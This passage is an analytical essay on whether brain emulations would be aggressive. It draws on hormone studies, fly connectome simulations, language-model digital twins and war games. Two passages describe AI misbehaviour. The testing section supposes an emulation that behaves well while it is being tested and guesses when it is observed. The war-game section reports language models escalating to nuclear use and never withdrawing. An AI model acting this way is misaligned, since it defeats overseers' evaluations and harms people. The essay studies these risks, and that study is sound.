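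Testosterone has a very weak measured link with aggression in human adults, although it is the hormone people most often blame for violence. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Shawn Geniole and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.05 between people's usual testosterone level and how aggressive they were, which corresponds to about 0.3% of the variation in aggression between people. The correlation was slightly higher in men, at about 0.07. In experiments where researchers gave people testosterone, the average effect was similarly small and not statistically significant.

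So setting an emulation's testosterone somewhat too high would probably make little difference. But these studies cover ordinary adult levels and short courses of the hormone. They don't show what would happen if an emulation had no sex hormones at all, or if its receptors responded ten times too strongly. They also don't measure how testosterone affected the brain before birth and at puberty. Some of those effects are now part of the brain's structure, so a good scan would copy them whatever the engineer did afterwards. Pinker, Zador and LeCun could therefore be right to connect testosterone with the drive to dominate, even though an adult's current level reveals little.

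The brain also constantly receives signals about hunger, pain, heartbeat and tiredness, and most people are more irritable when they are hungry or in pain. An emulation would get these signals from a simulated body, or not at all. If the simulated body sent a faint, constant pain signal, the emulation might be short-tempered for as long as it ran, even if the copy of the donor's brain were flawless.

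Finally, dead tissue does not preserve normal waking brain chemistry, so engineers will have to choose the starting level of every hormone and neuromodulator. They could aim for the donor's levels on a good morning, but their choice would still partly determine the emulation's mood when it wakes up.

### Would an emulation that works have the right motives?

Some supporters of emulation think these worries are exaggerated. They argue that any working emulation will have motives fairly close to its donor's, because the same intertwined mechanisms produce both thought and motivation. They accept that an emulation might have something like brain damage, but expect this to do less harm than mistakes in designing a machine's goals from scratch, where people are constantly tempted to give up some safety to finish sooner. They think emulation leaves less room for this trade-off because it is closer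 to all or nothing. The best way to reduce the risk would then be to prepare laws and institutions for emulations before they arrive.

Opponents of emulation research reply that nobody will emulate a whole person in one step. The brain's fast electrical signals are relatively easy to measure, but the slow changes in gene activity and cell shape that help people learn are much harder. So there will probably be a long period in which researchers can build useful partial emulations, which reproduce some of the brain's parts or learning methods but not a whole person.

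The opponents argue that the way researchers fill the gaps will make things worse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recordings of every cell in a working human brain will probably never be available. Researchers can infer some of the missing numbers from structure, since larger synapses in mouse cortex are reliably stronger. Where that fails, the obvious alternative is to use machine learning to adjust the unknown parts of the model until the whole performs well. But many mechanisms could perform well, and only a few would match the donor's. It is also much easier to reward a model for being useful than for being like a particular person. Each round of training could therefore make the emulation more capable and less human. The opponents imagine an emulation that behaves just like a human for thirty seconds but gradually becomes more alien because it learns by some inhuman rule.

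The opponents accept that a complete and accurate emulation would have roughly human values, and some of them think making one would be worth the risk. They mainly fear that AI companies would train partial emulations into something powerful and dangerous long before anyone finished a whole one. The two sides disagree about whether a brain model can become competent without also becoming humane.

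Among the wounded veterans, the men with damage only to the medial frontal cortex scored on average at the 67th percentile on the American forces' intelligence test after their injuries. The uninjured men scored at the 69th, and the head-injured men as a whole at the 54th. Yet the families of the men with medial frontal damage were among those reporting the most aggression. This counts against the supporters, because it shows that an emulation could work by any ordinary standard and still have lost some of its donor's restraint. But the aggression was mostly annoyance and shouting, which suggests that an otherwise good copy with a local fault would not be very dangerous.

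However, the veterans are a much better model of local faults than of gap-filling. Each man grew up with an intact brain, and after he was wounded, the rest of it still learned in the human way. If engineers replaced the brain's learning rule with one trained for performance, the difference would affect every part of the emulation and grow as the emulation learned. I don't expect the injury figures to be much of a guide to such a system, and nobody has better ones.

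### Learning without social drives

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has described how a partial emulation could be competent but not humane. In his account, the cortex uses a fairly uniform method to learn anything from chess to gossip, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, such as hunger, fear and compassion, that motivate people to use what they have learned. If researchers worked out the learning method first and ran it without the social drives, they could get an agent that predicts people very well but does not care what happens to them.

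Such an agent might never lose its temper, since it could lack the cells that start angry attacks. But it would also lack the compassion and guilt that stop most people from hurting someone in their way. Any aggression would be proactive, so insults would not trigger it.

Childhood brain injuries offer some indirect support. Brower and Price describe people who suffered frontal damage before the age of eight. As adults they were repeatedly impulsive and aggressive, could not imagine another person's experience, and reasoned about morality like children. People injured as adults also behave badly, but they had already learned how to treat others. This suggests that a missing part does more harm when a mind has to grow up without it. It is only an analogy, because these patients had damage to the frontal cortex, not to the drives that Byrnes has in mind.

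By the same reasoning, his argument applies most strongly to a system that learns from scratch. An emulation with its donor's memories but not the donor's compassion would start with a lifetime of considerate habits. It might keep them for years, or drop them one by one as it found it no longer minded when people were upset.

Byrnes favours connectomics, the mapping of whole brains, partly because of this danger. He estimates that the innate drives depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully characterise about ten groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could show researchers which groups to study first, though it would not reveal which cells produce compassion. He thinks it would add much less to existing knowledge of the cortex, which neuroscientists have studied for decades. A map also records the brain at a single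 moment, so it may show what an animal has learned but not how it learns.

Opponents of emulation research object that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and that anyone with the tools to copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex and train it. Byrnes largely agrees with them about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but he thinks the benefits of a map outweigh a small risk of speeding up dangerous AI.

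Byrnes also doubts Hanson's proposal that people could emulate a brain without understanding it, much as they port software. He points out that simulating a chip transistor by transistor is so slow that the fastest modern computers could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time this way. If he is right, the builders of an emulation will have to simplify the brain, which means deciding which of its features matter. They could easily leave out a social drive that nobody had identified.

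### Testing an emulation before relying on it

Researchers could look for such faults most safely in emulated animals, because experiments on real brains show how the emulations should behave. If they emulated a male mouse, they could stimulate its VMHvl and see whether it attacked, then silence the area and see whether it stopped. They could raise the stimulation gradually and check that mounting gave way to attack at the right point. They could also introduce a virtual male and a virtual female, and compare how the cells fired with recordings from living mice. Simulations of insect circuits have already passed simpler tests. If the mouse emulation failed, it would expose a fault in the method before anyone used it on a person, but if it passed, that would not show that the method captures human guilt.

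A human emulation would need its own tests, and the obvious ones are poor at finding this fault. The veterans with purely frontal wounds did not differ significantly from uninjured men in IQ or depression scores. Brower and Price warn that standard tests of planning and self-control can also miss orbitofrontal damage, and that some patients do well on tests but have terrible judgement in daily life. Asking the emulation whether hitting people is wrong would be no better, since a faulty emulation could still remember the right answer. Tests that target the orbitofrontal cortex look more promising. In one study, psychopathic criminals did worse on such tests than other criminals.

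Mostly, it was the wives of Vietnam veterans who noticed the change in them. Relatives could fill in a questionnaire like Grafman's about the donor before the scan, and again about the emulation afterwards. Ideally, they wouldn't know whether they were dealing with the emulation or with recordings of the donor. But they would need to see the emulation bored, tired and contradicted over many weeks, not just in a pleasant half-hour conversation.

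An operator could also restore a saved state thousands of times and provoke the emulation differently each time, which nobody can do with a person. If it never attacks in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that p, the chance that it attacks in such a situation, is below about 3/n, because the chance of seeing no attacks, (1 − p)^n, is 0.05 when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without an attack, p is probably below one in a thousand.

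The donor can't provide a comparable figure. Someone who stayed calm through 50 staged provocations might still attack in up to 6% of similar ones. If the emulation then attacked in 1% of its trials, nobody could tell whether it had a fault or had inherited the donor's temper. But the 1% rate would matter more than its cause to anyone deciding whether to trust the emulation with something important.

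Where engineers had to guess a value, such as how strongly serotonin acts on the amygdala, they could also run the emulation with several plausible values and compare how aggressively it behaved. The guess would not matter much if the emulation's temper hardly changed, but if it was gentle at one value and vicious at another, its good behaviour in the other tests would depend on the value the engineers had guessed.

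Faults in learning would be harder to find, because they might take months to show. A fast emulation could get through those months in hours, but its relatives could not interact with it at that speed, and a long test alone in an empty virtual room would make the effects of a fault hard to separate from those of isolation. Healthy people also change over time. If the emulation became harsher over a subjective year, the testers would have to decide whether the cause was a faulty learning rule or bad experiences during that year.

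Planned aggression would be the hardest kind to detect. An emulation that intended to attack later would have good reason to behave well during the tests, and one as intelligent as its donor might guess when it was being tested. Resetting it would erase what it had learned from earlier trials but not what the donor knew before the scan, so if the donor had read about these tests, every copy would know about them too.

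## What existing simulations of brains and people show

Nobody can yet test how an emulated person responds to provocation, but two kinds of existing program partly resemble emulated people. Neuroscientists run simulations built from the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain. These copy part of the brain mechanism of an animal that fights, as humans do, but has little else in common with us. Other researchers have language models imitate particular people, which copies what those people say but not how their brains work.

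### From a wiring map to a running fly

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 neurons from the brain of an adult female fruit fly. Signals from other neurons raise a simulated neuron's voltage, which steadily drains away. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a signal to other neurons, and its voltage resets.

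Two equations describe this. Let v be a neuron's voltage above its resting level, and g the input still acting on it:

dv/dt = (g − v) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse between the two if the firing neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires when v reaches 7 millivolts. Solving the equations for a single burst of input shows that a resting neuron fires only if it receives signals through about 160 synapses at once.

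Of these quantities, only the number of synapses comes from the map. Software predicts from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and Shiu and colleagues use the prediction to label the whole neuron excitatory or inhibitory. They give every neuron the same threshold and time constants, taken from earlier work on flies. They tuned only one number themselves, the 0.275 millivolts, so that a strong taste of sugar produced about 80% of the maximum firing in a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

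The simulation did well on feeding. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the real wiring.

They also tested 106 types of cell one at a time, in the simulation and in live flies, using light to switch the living cells on. The simulation predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would do nothing, four lifted it anyway. The simulation was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. Over all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, the simulation was right 91% of the time, or 84% if we leave out these 106.

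A more impressive success involved some taste neurons that earlier work had linked to a liking for salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from eating strong sugar. Live flies behaved as predicted.

One of the failures matters more for aggression. Live flies need a cell type called Usnea to feed normally, but it had no role in the simulation. Shiu and colleagues found evidence that Usnea works through neuropeptides, slow chemical messengers that their model leaves out. They also tested their assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When they made it excitatory and left all the connections the same, the simulated fly lost a form of restraint, because bitter tastes no longer suppressed its feeding.

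The model also treats neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine (an insect relative of noradrenaline) as ordinary excitatory cells. This made its predictions about sugar only slightly less accurate, but it could affect the accuracy of predictions about fighting much more, because serotonin and octopamine both affect how readily flies attack.

### A fly with a body

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim and its plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon Systems' more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the project as an integration of published parts, chiefly the brain model by Shiu, who now works at the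 company, and a virtual body with 87 joints.

The simulated brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When the fly touches virtual sugar, its taste neurons activate and the activity spreads through the brain model. The software then reads the firing of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them. Engineers at Eon Systems chose by hand how sharply a given firing rate should turn the fly. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the gait of real flies, then move the legs. The simulated fly has a visual system, but what it sees barely affects what it does. It has almost no hunger, hormones or learning. The company warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

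According to *Муха на экране* ("The Fly on the Screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, Eon has not published a peer-reviewed paper on the integration. The article also describes an experiment by Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington that shows why this matters. The group connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a virtual fly body through a small network trained to reproduce a fly's gait. The creature, which they called a digital sphinx, walked convincingly on six legs.

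A trained link between brain and body can produce lifelike movement almost regardless of which brain is attached. Someone could presumably train the same link to make the body lunge at its neighbours, but this wouldn't show whether worms are aggressive.

The popular videos that followed are even weaker evidence. After the release of a map of the male fly's nervous system, people posted clips of fly brains playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber, and of one trading cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. He explains that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly made little use of what it saw, and its creator admitted that it had overlearned a single track. Other hobbyists trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, and that program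 could have learned the task without the wiring.

He also points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of the flies' behaviour, whereas learning shapes far more of the mammalian cortex. A wiring map should therefore predict a fly's behaviour better than a person's. If a simulation mispredicts a fly's behaviour, we should expect the same method to be even less accurate for people.

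### The cells that make flies fight

Fruit flies fight over food and mates. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that males tend to lunge at their opponents while females headbutt them. Experimenters have found some of the cells responsible by switching them on and off in living flies.

The best known are the P1 neurons, which only males have. *Sequencing of distinct wing behaviors during Drosophila courtship* puts them at roughly 60 on each side of the brain. Other researchers had thought they served only courtship, but in 2015 Eric Hoopfer and colleagues reported that a large screen for neurons that promote fighting had led them to a group of 8 to 10 P1 cells. Males became aggressive when the team activated these cells weakly with light. With strong activation, they instead stuck out a wing, as they do when singing to a female, and began to fight only after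 the light went off. The males could stay ready to fight for minutes.

In the mouse hypothalamus, weak stimulation produces mounting and strong stimulation produces attack, the reverse of the order in flies. An engineer who relied on the mouse result to keep flies peaceful would choose weak stimulation, which makes flies attack.

A year earlier, Kenta Asahina and colleagues had found a second small cluster of cells that only males have. These cells release a neuropeptide called tachykinin. Activating them made males fight more and silencing them made males fight less, but neither changed how males courted females. Mutations in the gene for tachykinin, or in the gene for one of its likely receptors, weakened the effect of activating the cells. Since the model by Shiu and colleagues has no neuropeptides, a simulated male whose copies of these cells were perfectly wired would still lack one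 of the main ways they cause fights.

Female flies have their own cells that promote aggression. In 2020, Catherine Schretter and colleagues showed that activating a group of cells called aIPg made females more aggressive and silencing it made them less so. They also found in a wiring map that these cells connect to another cell type that promotes female aggression. The aIPg cells may act partly by controlling which visual information reaches the descending neurons, so that an aggressive female responds to a nearby fly she would otherwise ignore.

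No single group of neurons seems to control fighting in flies. *Social experience shapes fighting strategies in Drosophila* reports that silencing either the small P1 group or the tachykinin cells did not affect tussling, a more intense kind of fight between males that depends on a male's earlier social life. Silencing a different set of related neurons did reduce it. *Sex-specific behavioral feedback modulates sensorimotor processing and drives flexible social behavior* describes another related set, which males need in order to be provoked by another male's song. Deleting the P1 group and the tachykinin cells to make a fly peaceful might therefore stop it from lunging but not from tussling.

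In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (2025; final version in *Cell*, September 2026), Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped 166,691 neurons and their connections in the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly. They compared this map with existing maps of females and found 262 types of neuron that only males have, 69 that only females have, and 114 that both have but in different shapes. The male-only and differently shaped types make up about 5% of the neurons in the male's central brain. Including neurons that look the same in both sexes but connect to different partners raises the share to about 18%.

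Male and female flies have mostly the same cells for sensing and moving. They differ mainly in the regions between these cells, which combine information and determine the response. *Networks of sexually dimorphic neurons that regulate social behaviors in Drosophila* divides P1 and its close relatives into 48 cell types and finds them densely interconnected with two other groups of male-only neurons. Berg and colleagues also traced a possible switch between courting and fighting. A neuron that responds to courtship song inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits P1, so the song may release P1 from inhibition.

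These differences come from comparing very few animals. Berg and colleagues found that many apparent sex differences in cells that looked the same in males and females were faults in the imaging or tracing, and they had to check suspicious cases by hand. But if the main figures hold up, a lunging male and a headbutting female share nearly all their types of neuron. As with the attack area in mice, a small part of the brain can greatly change how an animal fights.

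### Has a simulated fly attacked anything?

No published connectome simulation appears to have reproduced an attack. Shiu and colleagues tested feeding and grooming, and Eon's simulated fly walks, grooms and eats. Eon's engineers have activated escape neurons in the brain model but have not yet connected them to the body.

Neither simulation could have lunged as a male fly does, because both use a female brain, which has no P1 neurons and none of the male tachykinin cells. A simulated female might still headbutt, since she would have aIPg cells, but nobody seems to have tried to make one do so.

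Each simulation by Shiu and colleagues also covered only one second of the fly's life, and took about five minutes on a single processor thread. Simulating ten minutes, enough to see whether a fighting mood persisted after a provocation, would take about 50 hours at that speed, which is feasible. The main obstacle is that neurons in the model lose most of their input within a few hundredths of a second, so a mood could last for minutes only if loops of neurons kept one another firing or if the researchers added slower chemistry.

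The male map includes the nerve cord as well as the brain, so someone could now attempt a proper test. They could activate the simulated P1 cells weakly, then strongly, and check whether fighting comes before singing, as it does in live males. They could then switch the activation off and see how long the mood lasts. They could also silence the tachykinin cells and check that the simulated male still courts.

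If a simulated male fly failed to fight, that would be poor evidence that emulations are gentle, because it would be more likely that the model lacked some of the chemistry that makes flies fight. If it passed every test, that would show that a program can reproduce an animal's aggression by copying its wiring and chemistry, which so far is only an inference.

### Language models that imitate particular people

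A program can also imitate an animal without using any information about its brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly controlled by an artificial neural network that was trained on recordings of real flies walking and flying. Similarly, people build "digital twins" of humans by giving a language model information about a particular person and asking it to answer as that person would.

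The most thorough test is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), who have since revised it to use the language model Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered a long social survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated all three two weeks later, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person's responses were.

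When people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. Twins given only a person's age, sex, race and similar facts matched that person's answers 60.4% of the time. Twins given the interview and the person's other survey answers matched them 72.8% of the time. The researchers withheld the answers the twins had to predict.

The best twins scored 72.8%, compared with 79.5% for people's agreement with themselves. The ratio of the two, 92%, overstates how well the twins captured individuals, because choosing the most common answer to every question would have scored 59.3% without any information about the person. Measured from that baseline, the best twins closed about two-thirds of the gap to people's agreement with themselves, and the twins with only basic facts closed almost none of it.

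The games are the part of the study closest to conflict. In one of them, the prisoner's dilemma, each player can earn more by betraying the other, but both earn less if both betray than if neither does. In another, a player decides how much money to give to a stranger. Two-hour interviews about people's lives helped the model considerably in predicting their politics, but neither the interviews nor the surveys helped it predict their choices in these games. People's choices differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21 on average. The twins' choices differed from those of the real people by 0.27 when the twins had basic facts and by 0.29 when they had full information. The twins also chose whatever would earn the most money more often than real people did.

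Other simulations have been less accurate. In 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies on a panel of Americans and on digital twins of them built from long questionnaires. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person and their twin was only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did. The gap between this result and Park's is probably due partly to newer models and partly to the outcomes, since what people say about their lives is a better guide to their opinions than to how they will act in an unfamiliar experiment. There is also no agreed way to run such tests. *InterviewSim* (2026), which builds its imitations from public interviews, states that the field lacks datasets and evaluation protocols for simulating real individuals at scale.

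None of these studies measured violence, and the twins' lack of variety is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them to study it. A small minority of people commit most violence, so an accurate model has to get the extremes right. Suppose that proneness to violence follows a bell curve and that dangerous people are those more than three standard deviations above average, or about one in 740. If the twins had the same average but a standard deviation only 80% as large, about one in 11,000 would cross that line, and the twins would leave out more than nine-tenths of the dangerous people.

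### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have also put language models in situations where people might choose violence. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams. The models either chose a team's actions directly or first wrote out a discussion between imaginary players.

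The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed on many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. How aggressive a model was depended on which one it was and on whether it had to write the players' discussion first. The discussions the models wrote had little of the disagreement one would expect among experts. Changing the players' backgrounds made no significant difference, even when the researchers told a model that all the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

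That last result is the most relevant here. A real pacifist and a real sociopath would run a war differently. The models' training data surely included enough for them to describe the difference, but the difference did not affect their choices.

Newer models are not obviously more restrained. In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, three recent models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly every game. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw, even when losing badly. The models played one another, so the study doesn't show how human experts would have played the same games. Experts can also be reckless in a game, since no one dies, and any war game is a doubtful guide to what real leaders would do.

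These models were playing a role and weren't built to copy a particular general, so their tendency to escalate isn't evidence that an emulated general would escalate. It does suggest that we shouldn't use a language model as a substitute for an emulated general, whether to show that the emulation is safe or that it is dangerous.

### Why copying behaviour is weaker than copying a brain

Developers train a program to imitate a person by adjusting it until its outputs match a record of what that person did in certain situations. Many different programs would match the record, and they can produce completely different outputs in a situation it doesn't include.

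The program trained on a mild man's letters, for example, would have to get its response to being cornered from other sources, such as the behaviour of characters in novels or the politeness that AI companies train into their products. If it stayed calm, that would mostly reflect the language model and would be little evidence of how the man himself would react.

The fly simulation shows a modest version of the advantage that an emulation would have. It was not trained on examples of flies refusing food, yet it correctly predicted that a little-understood set of taste neurons would discourage flies from eating. But it had this advantage only where the copied wiring determined its behaviour. Where the researchers had to fill a gap with an assumption, as they did with glutamate, its behaviour depended on that assumption.

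The errors in these imitations tell us something about brain emulation because they lean in particular directions instead of scattering evenly around the original person. The simulated twins in Park's study drifted towards typical answers and the choices that earn the most money, and Lamparth's simulated pacifists and sociopaths behaved like the same general. In each study, the language model filled in whatever the researchers had not specified about a person, and the same model did this for everyone.

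A partial emulation could have the same problem if its builders used one trained system to fill in what the scans had missed. Emulations of a thousand donors would then be more alike than the donors were. If the system was placid, some violent donors would yield fairly gentle emulations. A system that tended to escalate conflicts could pass that tendency to the emulations of a thousand people who had never shown it, and checking the donors' histories would not reveal the problem.

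Park's study also suggests how to look for this kind of drift. Donors could play games for real stakes, or face staged provocations, twice before the scan and a few weeks apart, and their emulations could then do the same. If a donor's choices changed by 20% between the two sessions, an emulation whose choices differed from his by 21% would match him about as well as he matched himself. But the testers should compare responses to the provocations separately from everything else. Park's twins matched their originals fairly closely on the survey as a whole, but that score gave no sign of how poorly they predicted the way those people would treat a stranger when money was at stake.

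## How life as an emulation could change a person

Suppose a schoolteacher who has never hit anyone is scanned accurately. Her emulation would wake up with her even temper, but in circumstances she has never faced. It would have a new body or none, and it might have no company, live through centuries of subjective time, or hold far more power than a teacher has over a class. Nobody can yet test how an emulation would react to any of this, so the evidence comes from studies of mice, prisoners, polar crews and people playing games for money.

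### Isolation

An operator could isolate a fast emulation without meaning to. At a speed-up of 1,000, two subjective weeks pass in about 20 minutes. If someone left the emulation running alone from Friday evening to Monday morning, it would experience about seven years without company.

In *The neuropeptide Tac2 controls a distributed brain state*, Zelikowsky, Hui and colleagues (2018) housed male mice alone for two weeks and then put a submissive stranger in each cage. The isolated mice attacked the stranger far more than mice that had lived in groups did. They also stayed frozen after a threat had passed, when the other mice had relaxed. Mice that had spent only 24 hours alone showed none of these changes.

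The researchers traced the aggression to a gene called Tac2, whose activity rose three- to eightfold in several brain regions during isolation. The gene produces a neuropeptide related to the tachykinin that makes male flies fight. Isolated mice attacked much less when given a drug that blocks the neuropeptide's receptor. Mice given the drug daily during isolation could return to their old cagemates without fighting, whereas untreated mice attacked theirs. Blocking the receptor in one part of the hypothalamus stopped the attacks but left the fear unchanged. The researchers also made mice that still lived in groups aggressive, but only when they both raised Tac2 levels and activated the cells that produce it.

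A later preprint from Zelikowsky's laboratory, *Co-release of opposing signaling molecules controls the escalation and release of aggression* (Gatlin, Gagon and colleagues, 2025), complicates this account. It reports that isolation makes female mice more aggressive too. It also examines Tac2 cells in the prefrontal cortex, which release both the neuropeptide and GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Reducing the neuropeptide there made isolated mice sniff and investigate a stranger less, but they attacked just as much. Stopping the cells from releasing GABA reduced the attacks. The same cells therefore affect aggression through two chemicals, and the neuropeptide's role depends on where in the brain it acts.

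Humans have a similar Tac2 system, as Zelikowsky noted in a Caltech news release, but nobody has shown that it makes lonely people violent. If it does, an accurate emulation would inherit the response, and an operator could block the simulated receptor as the drug does in mice. That might make the emulation safer, but the operator would also have one less reason to give it company.

Prisoners in solitary confinement are the closest human comparison. They typically spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell, with very little human contact. *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) pooled results on hostility and aggression from about 4,500 prisoners. Those who had been in solitary scored an average of 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had not. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prisoner from solitary scored higher than about 65% of the others.

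However, prisons often put people in solitary because they have been violent. To check whether mental illness explained their results, Luigi and colleagues left out a study of mentally ill prisoners, and the overall link between solitary and psychological symptoms became slightly stronger. But that check did not account for prior violence. One of the studies they reviewed followed prisoners for up to two months and found no significant difference in aggression between those in solitary and the rest.

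Labrecque and Smith (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Time Spent in Restrictive Housing Confinement*, took prior violence into account when they studied 9,016 men in one American state who had spent between 1 and 294 days in isolation, with an average of 17. In the year after the men returned to the general population, 31% committed violent misconduct. The number of days in isolation did not predict who would do so, but men who had previously been violent in prison had about 54% higher odds. Earlier research on short stays also found little or no effect. In one comparison of men who had already been violent in prison, those who went to solitary behaved no differently afterwards from similar men who did not.

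Isolation may well make prisoners feel more hostile, but there is much less evidence that it makes them attack people. Isolation does not seem to make prisons safer either. *We just needed to open the door* describes a North Dakota prison that cut its use of solitary confinement as punishment by 99%. Violent infractions fell from 2.17 to 1.98 a month per 100 residents, while fights and assaults, counted separately, did not change significantly.

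We can't infer much from any of this about the effects of seven years alone. Most of the men in Labrecque and Smith's study were isolated for weeks, and even a prisoner in solitary hears other people and sees the guard who brings the food.

A team of emulations running much faster than everyone else would be more like a crew spending the winter in Antarctica, because its members would have company but couldn't get away from one another. In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) followed about a dozen people through ten months at Concordia Station. Loneliness, suspicion and conflict increased, and the crew became less cohesive. People reported more conflict and suspicious thoughts in periods when wearable sensors showed that they spent more time near one another.

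*The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance* reports a similar pattern in Antarctic winter crews. In the first month, 29.6% of the members noticed at least moderate conflict in their relationships. By the sixth month, 73.0% did, and scores for anger and hostility had also risen. The crews were reporting feelings and quarrels, not violence. Some of the strain also came from the physical environment. According to *Living on the edge*, winter darkness disturbs sleep, as does the thin air at Concordia, and an emulation's environment would not need to include either.

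Isolation is probably the easiest of these changes to prevent. *Reasons for medical consultation among members of the Indian Scientific Expeditions* reports that psychological problems are rare at India's Maitri station, and suggests that its games, library, television and place of worship may be the reason. An operator could provide all of these in software. Giving an emulation company need not cost much more, because hardware that runs one emulation at ten times human speed could instead run ten at human speed, if it had enough memory. But the crew of about a dozen at Concordia still quarreled, so emulations would also need ways to avoid one another and to meet new people.

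### A different body

Even if engineers copied all the hormones and body signals discussed earlier without error, the emulation would still have to live in a body that wasn't the donor's.

Sensory deprivation becomes unpleasant within days. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room wearing translucent goggles and cardboard cuffs that dulled their sense of touch. The students became restless and irritable, many hallucinated, and few lasted more than two or three days. An emulation without a body would have even less to sense and, unlike the students, could not leave.

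Losing bodily feedback might also weaken an emulation's anger. In 1966, the psychologist George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal cord injuries, most of whom said they felt anger less strongly than before. Later studies mostly failed to find this loss of emotion, and some people reported stronger feelings after their injury. Even if Hohmann was right, an emulation without a body might still act aggressively. One of the men he interviewed still shouted when he saw an injustice, though he said his anger had lost its heat.

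A replacement body could also change behaviour. In 2007, Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson gave people tall or short bodies in virtual reality and had them negotiate how to split money. People with tall bodies proposed splits that favoured themselves more, and people with short bodies were about twice as likely as the others to accept an unfair offer. Later experiments with virtual bodies have found broadly similar effects, small to moderate in size. But these participants wore their new bodies for less than an hour, and the teacher's emulation might wear one for decades. The effect could build up over that time, or disappear as she got used to her height.

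The risk of pain and injury also discourages most people from fighting. If the teacher's virtual body could not feel pain or be injured, she would lose that reason for restraint, although her punches would not harm her opponent either. But she might get used to attacking without consequences, and then attack someone through a robot or damage their files.

Most of these problems are preventable because the operator chooses the body, but the operator can't give back the original one. With present methods, the scan would have destroyed the teacher's brain, and her emulation would remember a husband who might regard himself as a widower. Such grief need not make anyone violent, but she would have suffered a serious loss even if nobody had treated her badly.

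### Long subjective time

No one has studied how centuries of subjective experience would change a person. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, and psychologists have rarely followed the same people for more than half that time.

In one of the longest studies of personality, teachers rated Scottish schoolchildren at about age 14 on six traits, including self-confidence and the stability of their moods. In 2016, Mathew Harris and colleagues reported the results for 174 of them at about age 77, when they and someone who knew them well rated the same traits. None of the simple correlations between the two ages could be distinguished from zero, but a more complex analysis, which allowed for differences between raters, found some continuity in how stable people's moods were.

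There are two ways to extend such evidence beyond a human lifetime. Suppose, as before, that the correlation between someone's aggressiveness now and twenty years later is 0.5. If the correlation halves every twenty years, then after t years it is

r(t) = 0.5^(t/20).

After a century, r is about 0.03, so the donor's temper would tell us almost nothing about the emulation's. But people might instead keep returning to a fixed core of temperament, in which case the correlation would fall towards some minimum and stay there. If that minimum were 0.3, the formula would be

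r(t) = 0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)^(t/20).

This also gives 0.5 after twenty years, but it never falls below 0.3. The Scottish results look more like the first formula, but adolescence, ageing and the change of raters could each have lowered the correlations, so the results can't show which formula is right.

If the correlation between a donor's temper and the emulation's weakened, observers could no longer reliably predict one from the other, but this would not mean that the emulation was more aggressive. Biological adults usually become less violent as they age, but an emulation's brain would not age unless someone simulated ageing. Nobody knows whether two hundred years of experience alone would have the same calming effect.

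In a 2025 online debate about emulation, a supporter was not very worried about changes in an emulation's values. He argued that people usually approve of how their values have changed, and said he could not imagine hating his younger self enough to want him dead. A critic replied that this approval is mostly circular, because we judge our old values by our new ones. He could easily imagine that after hundreds of years he would become someone he would now find horrifying. The critic's reply seems right as far as it goes, since a violent emulation's approval of its own changes would not reassure its victims. The supporter accepted that running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything around it could drive it insane, but he thought a competent operator would avoid doing so.

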